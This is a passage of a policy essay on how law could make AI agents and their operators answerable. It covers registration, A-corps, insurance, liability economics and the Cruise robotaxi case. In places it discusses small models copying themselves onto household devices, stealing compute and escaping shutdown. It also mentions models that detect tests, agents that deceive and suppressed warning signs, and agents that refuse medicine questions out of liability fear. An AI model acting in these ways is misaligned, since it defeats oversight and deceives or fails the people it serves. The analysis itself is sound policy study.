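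Critics in the Argentine Senate raised concerns about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The government revived the debate in August despite the criticism (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). The bill was still in committee on 19 August, when La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reported that specialists had given senators conflicting advice.

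### When an agent doesn't have to pay for computing power

The case for the A-corp depends on the claim that agents can't do much without lawful resources. Arbel and colleagues compare a model's weights, copied to a secret folder, to DNA in a test tube, because the weights do nothing until someone runs them. A cloud company would rather sell computing power to a registered A-corp, which it can sue, than to an anonymous agent.

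This is persuasive about computing power that an agent has to buy, but less so about computing power it can steal. In tests by AISI, earlier models were good at obtaining computing power from providers but could not yet complete every step of copying themselves. Zhou and Freeman (2026) explain in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that Anthropic's researchers now think small models may be only months from being able to spread across cheap household devices without a data centre. Nobody could switch such a system off from a central point. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, emphasises that the models are cheap and freely available, so their developers couldn't shut them down either.

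Such an agent would still need computing power, but the owners of the televisions and ovens would be paying for it without knowing. Even if the agent had an A-corp and a court dissolved it, the agent would carry on. Zhou and Freeman expect such agents to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. Small models can also do less than large ones. The argument about resources fails for small agents that steal what they need, but it is stronger for the most capable agents, because the largest models need expensive hardware that few companies supply. The small agents are more like computer viruses than businesses, and better security on household devices would do more to stop them than company law.

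Donated computing power is easier to deal with. Someone might lend an agent a few servers out of sympathy or for a share of its earnings, and that person can be traced through an address or an electricity bill. A law could treat anyone who knowingly hosts an unregistered agent as its operator, which would give the regulator someone to contact and discourage such loans. Limiting the law to people who host knowingly would protect the owners of hijacked devices, such as televisions.

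### Making the AI itself the defendant

Registration and A-corps both assume that a responsible human exists. For an agent with none, Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing from maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is in another country, behind several shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. A court can "arrest" the ship in port and, if the owner doesn't appear and pay, sell it or its cargo to compensate the victim. Similarly, a court could seize an AI system's money or "arrest" its software.

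Leibo and colleagues treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate. Lawmakers could make an AI subject to penalties without giving it a vote, and let it make contracts without deciding whether it was conscious. The bundle can also emphasise rights, as with New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017 partly because local Māori regard it as an ancestor. An orphan agent that harms people needs a bundle that emphasises duties, as a ship's does, rather than protections like the river's.

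Ship arrest works because a ship has to enter port and can't be in two ports at once. An agent can run as several copies in different places, so if a court seizes one, the others may continue as before. Money is a better target, provided that a bank or another company within the court's reach controls it. Seizing the money would compensate the victim and might leave the agent unable to pay for its servers, whether or not the agent responds to penalties as a person would.

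#### Whether personhood would protect the people behind the agent

The main objection is that humans could hide behind such a defendant. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, mainly because they would be useful for crime. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) summarises LoPucki's concern as evasion of responsibility. A fraudster could launch an agent, collect its profits through a third party and claim that nobody owns it. If the law accepted the agent as the only defendant, victims could claim only the money left in its account, and the fraudster would keep the rest.

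Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for A-corps, although they are open to changing this if experience shows that owners should pay more. They argue that existing rules already let courts reach an owner who directed the wrongdoing, used the company to hide fraud or gave it too little money. These rules help only if the victim knows who the owner is, so the case for limited liability depends heavily on disclosure of ownership. Brensing would instead place each AI-run company under a holding company that humans control and that is ultimately liable. This offers more protection, but it doesn't work for orphans, which have nobody to control the holding company.

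Lawmakers may not need to make AI agents legal persons. The law firm Jones Walker explains that under Gervais and Nay's approach, courts could attribute an AI system's conduct to people or companies without changing the system's legal status. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that existing law places duties only on persons, so telling an AI agent to obey it requires nothing of the agent. He and his co-author want agents to have their own duties but do not argue for making them persons.

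A narrow power to seize an orphan agent's money seems worth having, as long as it adds to claims against humans instead of replacing them. Anyone who launched the agent or knowingly profited from it should remain liable. Otherwise, people would have a reason to hide their connection to their agents.

### How the proposals compare with a licensed operator

The table compares the three proposals with an operator's licence modelled on the 2024 Act.

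| | Licensed operator | Registered agent (Blycha and colleagues) | A-corp (Arbel and colleagues) | AI as defendant (Leibo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A company on a public register | A legal person named for each agent and copy | Disclosed human owners, and a digital key | The AI system itself |
| Assets a victim can reach | The operator's, which a regulator has checked | Those of the person named | The A-corp's, but usually not the owners' | Whatever money the AI controls |
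| Deterrence | Falls on the company and its managers | Falls on the person named | Falls on the owners' investment, and perhaps on the AIs | Falls on the AI, if it responds to losses |
| Easiest escape | Run the agent without a licence | Act where nobody checks the register | Steal computing power, or leave little money in the company | Move money or copies out of reach |

The licence does best on assets and deterrence, because a regulator can check a company's finances before its agents start work, and people at the company have jobs and reputations to lose. It is weakest at linking a particular act to a particular operator. Registration would fill that gap, and the two could be combined by including a licence number in each agent's digital pass.

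A bank that already has a licence, money and staff gains little from putting its agents in a separate A-corp, apart from limited liability, which victims have most reason to dislike. An A-corp may suit someone who wants an agent to trade independently and is willing to risk a fixed sum on it. Treating the AI as the defendant is a last resort when every other method has failed to find anyone answerable.

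### Refusing service to unregistered agents

All of these schemes depend on someone turning away unregistered agents. Arbel and colleagues don't think businesses would do enough of this voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by a driverless machine has no chance to check its registration beforehand. Agents can lie about who they work for. Money launderers prefer anonymous partners, and many honest businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to present credentials and businesses to verify them. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm, and unregistered agents would lose access to the financial system.

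Cloud companies, payment networks and online platforms are the obvious places to impose checks on agents, but each can see or control only part of what an agent does. A cloud company can cut off an agent's computing power, though it may not know what its customer's software is doing. A payment network can block a transfer but not an abusive email. A marketplace can close an agent's account, but the agent can open another elsewhere. Checks on payments are probably the most useful, because banks already have to identify their customers and most profitable wrongdoing involves moving money.

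#### What happens to privacy

Arbel and colleagues compare their credential to a bank card. The shop learns that the card is valid, but the bank keeps the cardholder's name private unless a court asks for it. But they also want changes in an A-corp's ownership recorded publicly, where a shop could look them up. A person whose agent buys medicine or books a clinic appointment might not want to be identified this way. Keeping individual owners' names on a register that only courts and regulators can see would solve most of the problem.

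A bigger difficulty is that people acting for themselves would face no new checks, so an agent could avoid registration by posing as a person. To catch it, a website would have to establish which visitors are human, and the surest way is to ask everyone for identification. That would burden the people the rule was supposed to leave alone. Limiting the rule to transactions where businesses already check identity, such as opening a bank account, would avoid this but would miss a good deal of misconduct elsewhere.

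#### Competition and open models

A duty to refuse unregistered agents would also give large platforms an excuse to refuse their rivals' agents. Amazon may have had good security reasons for suing Perplexity over its agents, but it also has a commercial interest in how people shop on its site. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring platforms to accept any validly registered agent unless they can give a specific reason to refuse it.

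The effect on open models depends on whether the law registers developers or operators. If businesses could deal only with agents built on an approved developer's model, a student who ran a downloaded model at home would be shut out, and the largest developers would have less competition. If the law registered operators instead, and the fee was low, the student could register like anyone else and answer for what the agent did.

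Arbel and colleagues offer a lighter version that would apply only to high-risk fields, such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, and to settings where strangers can get hurt, such as roads. This seems a better place to start than a rule for the whole internet. The checks would apply where mistakes do the most harm, and regulators could find out how many honest users the checks turned away before extending them.

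#### Agents run from abroad

Even an easily identified foreign operator may ignore a British regulator. In such cases, having intermediaries refuse to deal with unregistered agents works better than fines. A bank in London can decline a payment from an unregistered agent wherever the operator is based, so an operator that wants British customers has a reason to register. Arbel and colleagues expect that large markets could act alone in this way until countries agree to recognise one another's registers.

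Recognition would create a new weakness if governments granted it too freely. LoPucki feared that companies run by algorithms would register in countries with light rules, as shipowners often do. Arbel and colleagues reply that strict countries can still control access to their markets and to computing power. This works only if those countries check whether a foreign register verifies its owners' names, and reject its credentials when it doesn't. Even then, the controls wouldn't affect an agent that needs neither their customers nor their data centres.

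## What answerability does to developers' incentives to align their agents

A company that expects to pay for the harm its AI agents cause has a reason to prevent that harm. One way is to improve the agents' alignment, meaning how far they do what their developers and users intend and what the law requires, even when nobody is checking. Long before AI agents existed, economists had a well-developed theory of what makes this incentive stronger or weaker, but there is little evidence yet on AI agents. No country appears to license the companies that run them, and the penalties in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act are not yet in force.

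### When safety pays for itself

In the standard model, a company spends money on safety if the expected penalties it avoids exceed the cost. Suppose a company trains and runs its own purchasing agent, which has a 4% chance each year of causing £50m of harm. For £0.8m a year, the company could train and test the agent better and cut that chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall by £1.5m a year, from £2m to £0.5m, so the work would be worthwhile for society. The company's incentive to do it depends on how much of the harm the company would bear.

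| The company's position | Loss if the harm happens | Yearly saving from the lower risk | Does it spend £0.8m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays in full | £50m | £1.5m | Yes |
| It has only £20m of assets | £20m | £0.6m | No |
| It has £20m and would also lose a licence worth £15m | £35m | £1.05m | Yes |
| It pays in full, but victims trace only half of such harms to it | £25m on average | £0.75m | No |

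In this example, a company needs at least £26.7m at stake before the work pays for itself.

The licence matters because it can stop the owners of a bankrupt company from starting again. A £50m claim would bankrupt the company with £20m anyway, but without a licensing law its owners could start a new company the next day and run the same agent. If the regulator refused them a second licence, they would lose the future profits as well. This works only if the regulator checks who is behind each application.

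Doubling the penalty would make up for the half of harms that nobody traces, but only if the company could pay £100m. Better records of what agents do would have the same effect without a larger penalty.

In practice, nobody can currently say that a given amount of alignment work would cut an agent's risk from 4% to 1%. A developer may also lose customers over a badly behaved agent even if no court or regulator acts. The figures therefore indicate the direction in which each change pushes a company, but not reliably the size of the effect.

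### Companies that can't pay for the harm

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the first full economic analysis of how such companies behave. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the company's assets. Society is best off when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as low as possible. If *y* is smaller than *h*, the company instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, because it can't lose more than it has. It therefore takes less care the fewer assets it has, and none below some level.

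Such a company may also run an agent that it shouldn't run at all. Suppose the company with £20m makes a profit of £1m a year from the purchasing agent. Without safety work, it expects to lose £0.8m a year (4% of £20m), so it runs the agent. But the agent isn't worth running even with safety work, because the work and the remaining expected harm would together cost £1.3m.

The problem is smaller when the company is liable only for carelessness. A company that takes proper care then owes nothing, so spending £0.8m on the work removes its whole expected loss instead of three-quarters of it. A company with £20m would save £0.8m, exactly what the work costs. With slightly more money it would choose to be careful, whereas under strict liability it would need £26.7m. But this advantage depends on a court being able to say what proper care is, which is doubtful for alignment.

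AI agents may make the problem more common, because the harm they can do depends little on the size of the firm that runs them. Two people with rented computing power could run thousands of agents. A large corporate group could also put its agents into a subsidiary with few assets.

A regulator could require every operator to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this excludes some firms that should be allowed to operate. An accident at a chemical plant, for example, might cost several million dollars but be so unlikely that the expected loss is only $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some owners willing to cover the expected loss. Shavell shows that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm. Lawmakers could also threaten managers with prison, which deters them even when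 their companies have nothing left to lose, but trials and prisons are expensive.

### When the developer can fix the agent and the operator pays

Often one company trains the model and another runs the agent. The developer can then improve the agent's alignment, but the operator pays if the agent does harm.

In theory this need not matter. If the operator would have to pay the full £50m, the lower risk is worth £1.5m a year to the operator, and the developer can provide it for £0.8m. The operator could offer £1.1m a year for a safer model, leaving both companies better off. The developer could also promise to reimburse the operator for any harm the model caused, and the developer would then get the £1.5m saving itself.

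But this pressure often won't reach the developer. An operator with only £20m would offer at most £0.6m for the safer model, which is less than the developer's costs.

Most models also have many customers. If 300 operators shared the £1.5m benefit equally, each would gain £5,000 a year, and none would pay for the work on its own. The developer could charge each of them another £3,000 and collect £0.9m, but only if they believed the model was safer. They can't easily check this, and a developer that had skipped the work could make the same claim. A furniture maker also lacks the bargaining power to change a large developer's standard terms.

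Even a perfect bargain between the two companies leaves out any harm that neither expects to pay for. For example, if a supplier never discovers an agent's lie, the harm from that lie doesn't affect the price of the model.

A regulator can avoid much of this by penalising the developer directly, as the Act will allow with the self-driving entity. Shavell argues that making a second party liable reduces risk to the extent that the second party has money to lose and can control the party that does the harm. A large AI developer usually has the money, but it has much less control once somebody has downloaded its model and removed the safeguards.

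### What insurance can pass on

Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims were paid even if the company could not afford to pay them. Its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can tell if a company has done the safety work. If it can, a fair premium for £50m of cover is £0.5m a year with the work and £2m without it. Even the company with £20m would then do the work, because it would save £1.5m a year on its premium.

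If the insurer can't tell whether the company has done the work, the premium is the same either way and the company has no reason to spend anything on it. This can be worse than no insurance, because an uninsured company with £30m would save £0.9m by doing the work, and full cover would remove that incentive. Shavell concludes that when insurers can't observe care, a minimum asset rule may be better than compulsory insurance. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently fearing that it would make people careless.

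Insurers have trouble observing alignment for the same reasons regulators have trouble testing it. Insurers can more easily check whether an agent has a spending limit, an off switch and someone on call. Premiums will therefore probably encourage those controls before they encourage better-behaved models.

An insurer that covers hundreds of operators is better placed than any one of them to notice when claims cluster around one developer's model. It can then charge more to everyone who uses that model, which gives the developer a commercial reason to improve it. Clifford Chance favours compulsory insurance for companies that deploy high-risk agents, or a shared fund that they all pay into, and expects premiums to reflect the risk of each system. A fund that charged every member the same would not give developers this incentive.

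#### What insurers are doing in 2026

Insurers have not settled how to cover AI agents. Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But those policies are usually written for break-ins. If a company gives an agent access to its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent exploits one and exposes customers' data, there is no outside hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base prices. Some are discussing exclusions for cases where one model causes losses at many companies at once, though an insurer's wider view would be most useful in those cases.

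General liability insurers seem more cautious. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI, the widest of which applies to injury and property damage. A lawyer quoted there has seen more insurers ask American state regulators for permission to use them. By November, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that policies that don't mention AI may lead to disputes over claims.

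Some firms are trying to let insurers observe their clients' precautions. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Shavell's theory supports an arrangement like this, because the insurer would see the client's precautions and lose money if they were poor. Harbor raised $10 million in October 2026, so it is far too early to say whether its clients' agents behave better.

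### Penalties for near-catastrophes

No company or insurer could pay for the worst harms an AI system might cause, such as helping terrorists build a biological weapon. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes charging companies for such risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far worse, a court would add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe.

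In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and tricks or pressures people into joining it. A hundred of them suffer harm worth $100,000 each, or $10 million in all. The court finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so the court awards each of the hundred $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

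American courts would find this hard at present, because they generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award many times the compensation. Here the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks that legislation could remove these obstacles. A bigger problem is that a jury could choose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, which would reduce the award to $200 million, and nobody could show which figure was right. Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, but a company may have to pay the full amount of a verdict based on a bad estimate, whereas a regulator can revise one.

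The proposal also works only on companies that can pay. A developer worth hundreds of billions might change its plans to avoid a $2 billion award, but a small fraction of that sum would bankrupt a start-up. Partly for this reason, Weil would require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find an insurer or enough capital couldn't release its model. Because insurers are cautious in 2026, this requirement could amount to a ban on the most capable models, which some supporters might welcome.

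Weil acknowledges that the approach fails if catastrophes are unlikely to come with smaller warnings. In the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he adds that companies might learn to eliminate the warnings without reducing the underlying danger. For example, a developer could train a model to stop telling small lies that people notice, without changing whatever made it willing to deceive. He would limit punitive damages to cases where the measures that prevent the small harm also tend to prevent the large one, but a court may find that hard to judge.

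### The incentive not to look

A company that monitors its agents finds out what they do wrong, but a victim's lawyer can later ask for the records. Suppose that victims can trace all the harm done by a company's agents if it keeps detailed logs, and only half if it doesn't. If the agents have a 4% chance each year of causing £50m of harm, the company expects to pay £1m a year without logs. If it starts keeping logs and changes nothing else, it expects to pay £2m a year. Monitoring therefore saves it money only if it uses what it learns to cut the risk by more than half.

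Near-miss damages would make this worse, since a company's own log of a near miss would be the best evidence for an enormous award.

The Act's offences of withholding or falsifying safety information partly counter this, because they make hiding a known problem riskier than admitting it. But they don't cover problems that a company never looked for, so they could also make ignorance more attractive. Lawmakers would therefore need to add a duty to look. They could require operators to keep logs and run specified monitors, and let courts presume that an agent caused the harm if its operator had kept no logs, so that the operator would gain nothing from its ignorance.

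Companies also need some benefit from reporting what they find. If a regulator heavily fines a company for every honest report, the company's engineers will soon learn to put less in writing. Lower penalties for self-reported problems would help, as long as letting the agent do harm still costs the company more than preventing it.

### Cruise in San Francisco

The best real test of these ideas involves driverless cars. In October 2023 Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco under state permits. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its system didn't detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting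 A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. She was seriously injured.

The next morning, Cruise staff described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems stopped that part from playing. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but its written report that day and a second report on 11 October left out the dragging. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, as NHTSA's *Consent Order* sets out.

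By then, on 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for commercial service. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave several grounds, including that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but it temporarily stopped all operations.

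#### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that Cruise's staff had not intended to deceive regulators and blamed poor leadership and bad decisions, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Luu, who published detailed notes on the report, quotes its finding that Cruise's leaders were "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that their car had caused the crash. Cruise acknowledged the report's conclusion that, when the video failed, its staff hadn't told officials that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

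Yet Cruise later accepted responsibility for a federal charge of submitting a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. This is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, and an investigator the company pays may judge it kindly. Cruise handed over the full video, which suggests that it had no careful plan to hide the dragging. Under the British Act, prosecutors could avoid much of this dispute because they won't have to prove that a company meant to mislead.

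#### What it cost

Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors could revive the criminal charge if Cruise broke the agreement within three years. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise also faced a possible $1.5 million state fine over the alleged cover-up and offered to pay $75,000 instead. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in driverless cars, settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

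These payments come to about $2.1 million, less than a thousandth of the $3.48 billion Cruise lost in 2023 (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). Losing the permits was far more serious, because Cruise couldn't carry passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco without them. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" (quoted in EV InFocus, *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry*).

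In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise and might have given up even without the crash. The incomplete reports can't have helped the business, but it would be wrong to say they ended it.

The case supports the model's result that losing a licence can matter much more than a fine. It also shows a danger that the simple model leaves out. The more a licence is worth, the more a company stands to lose by admitting a fault, so the threat of losing it can encourage the company to hide faults as well as to improve safety. Cruise's reports were incomplete despite that threat.

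In its order, NHTSA tried to deal with this by requiring Cruise to report regularly, even if nothing had gone badly wrong. Every 90 days, Cruise had to describe its software updates, its safety benchmarks and its cars' material traffic violations, including unticketed ones. Cruise had to report only the violations it knew about, so it still had some reason not to look for them.

### What a penalty would reward

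Penalties encourage developers to do whatever reduces penalties, which may or may not include aligning their agents. The kind of alignment they best encourage is probably obedience to the law. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", meaning agents that refuse to break the law even when doing so would benefit the people they work for. A law-following purchasing agent would refuse to import glue without a permit, even if its operator told it to. The proposal draws on the law of human agents, who remain accountable for their own offences. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, that rule helps to stop employers from profiting by passing harm on to other people.

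Developers would have a good reason to build law-abiding agents if each offence cost them money. Customers might not want such agents, though, because an agent that ignores awkward rules may look more useful. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) think it is essential to verify that agents will obey the law before governments give them official powers.

An agent can follow the law and still be badly aligned. It might lawfully send a small supplier 10,000 requests for quotations in a night, or exploit a loophole that its operator would be ashamed of. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale, such as when many agents learn to get round the safeguards against market manipulation. Penalties based on existing law would do nothing about harms that the law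 doesn't yet recognise.

If a licence depends mainly on a test, developers will also spend money on passing it. This is a particular problem with models that can recognise when they are being tested. Suppose it costs £0.1m to train an agent to do well in the regulator's test and £0.8m to make it behave well everywhere. A company that faces no penalties after it gets the licence will choose the cheaper option. Penalties for what the agent does in use make the more expensive option worth considering, so a licensing scheme needs both the test and the penalties.

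A developer worried about liability can also make its agent refuse too much. An agent that declines every question about medicines will never give fatal advice about them, but it will also fail to warn someone about a dangerous combination. The developer would have to pay damages for the fatal advice, while patients bear most of the harm from the missing warning. Competition limits this, since customers will leave an agent that refuses too often. Weil argues that governments should subsidise AI's wider benefits directly instead of excusing developers from paying for harm. That seems right in principle, although subsidies are easier to direct at research projects than at millions of useful answers.

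#### Known precautions and new ones

Weil prefers strict liability to negligence because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. A company liable only for carelessness can stop working on safety once it has taken the usual precautions. If it must pay for all the harm its systems cause, it gains from inventing better precautions. Weil also argues that detailed regulations spread established methods well but do little to encourage new ones.

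The argument for strict liability conflicts with Shavell's finding that negligence gives poor companies a stronger incentive to take care, but the two arguments may suit different companies. Strict liability makes sense for a large developer, which can afford to pay for harm and to do original research. A small operator can do neither, but under a negligence rule it can avoid ruinous liability by following a clear list of precautions.

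### Keeping a human in charge on paper

A company's cheapest response to a licensing law may be to avoid being covered by it. If the law covered only agents that act without human approval, a company could hire a clerk for £40,000 a year to approve everything its agent proposed. It would then save the cost of the licence, and perhaps the £0.8m of safety work as well. Reed and colleagues rely on firms to prevent such rubber-stamping, but a firm that hired the clerk to avoid a licence has little reason to prevent it.

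The clerk would also be easy to blame, and has even less money to pay damages than a small company. Lawmakers can remove much of the incentive to use a clerk this way by making the employer liable for whatever the clerk approves, as employers already are for many of their staff's mistakes. They should also check whether the clerk actually reviews the agent's actions. The regulator could test this by adding a few obviously bad actions to the queue, such as an order far larger than the company could use, though this is an inference and not a published proposal. If the clerk approved one, the regulator would treat the agent as unsupervised.

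Not all companies that keep a human in charge do so to avoid the rules. Uber and Wayve's London cars, for example, need no operator's licence because each has a trained driver who can take over. A licensing law that persuaded companies to supervise their agents properly would be useful even if few of them applied for a licence.

### Regulators who depend on the companies they regulate

All of this assumes a regulator willing to impose penalties. "Regulatory capture" happens when a regulator comes under the influence of the companies it is supposed to control. Stamp thinks the risk is high for autonomous systems because the companies know much more about their technology than the regulator does, and governments increasingly rely on them. The influence can also spread to other parts of government, which Stamp calls "State capture".

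Settling each company's duties in advance, as Stamp recommends, should help with the first approval, because a company that can't earn revenue without approval has a strong reason to cooperate. But a licensing scheme gives companies a single agency to lobby for years, and once thousands of businesses depend on one developer's agents, a minister will hesitate to suspend that developer's licence. Published decisions and independent investigators would make favours easier to spot. Private lawsuits also help, because a victim can go to court even if the regulator does nothing.

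The law may favour large firms even if nobody lobbies for that outcome. A licence that costs £0.5m a year to maintain takes a tenth of the revenue of a firm with £5m in sales, but a negligible share of a very large firm's. Large developers can therefore support strict rules and expect to lose some competitors.

The main reply is that small firms may have an unfair advantage now. In the example at the start, the company with £20m skips the safety work and can undercut a richer rival that does it, because strangers bear most of the extra risk. Making the small company carry that risk removes a hidden subsidy. The company wouldn't need to hold £50m in reserve if it did the safety work and an insurer that could verify this charged it a fair premium of £0.5m. A small firm that couldn't find such an insurer would be shut out even if its agent was safe, so before making insurance compulsory, a government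 would have to make sure that someone was willing to sell it.
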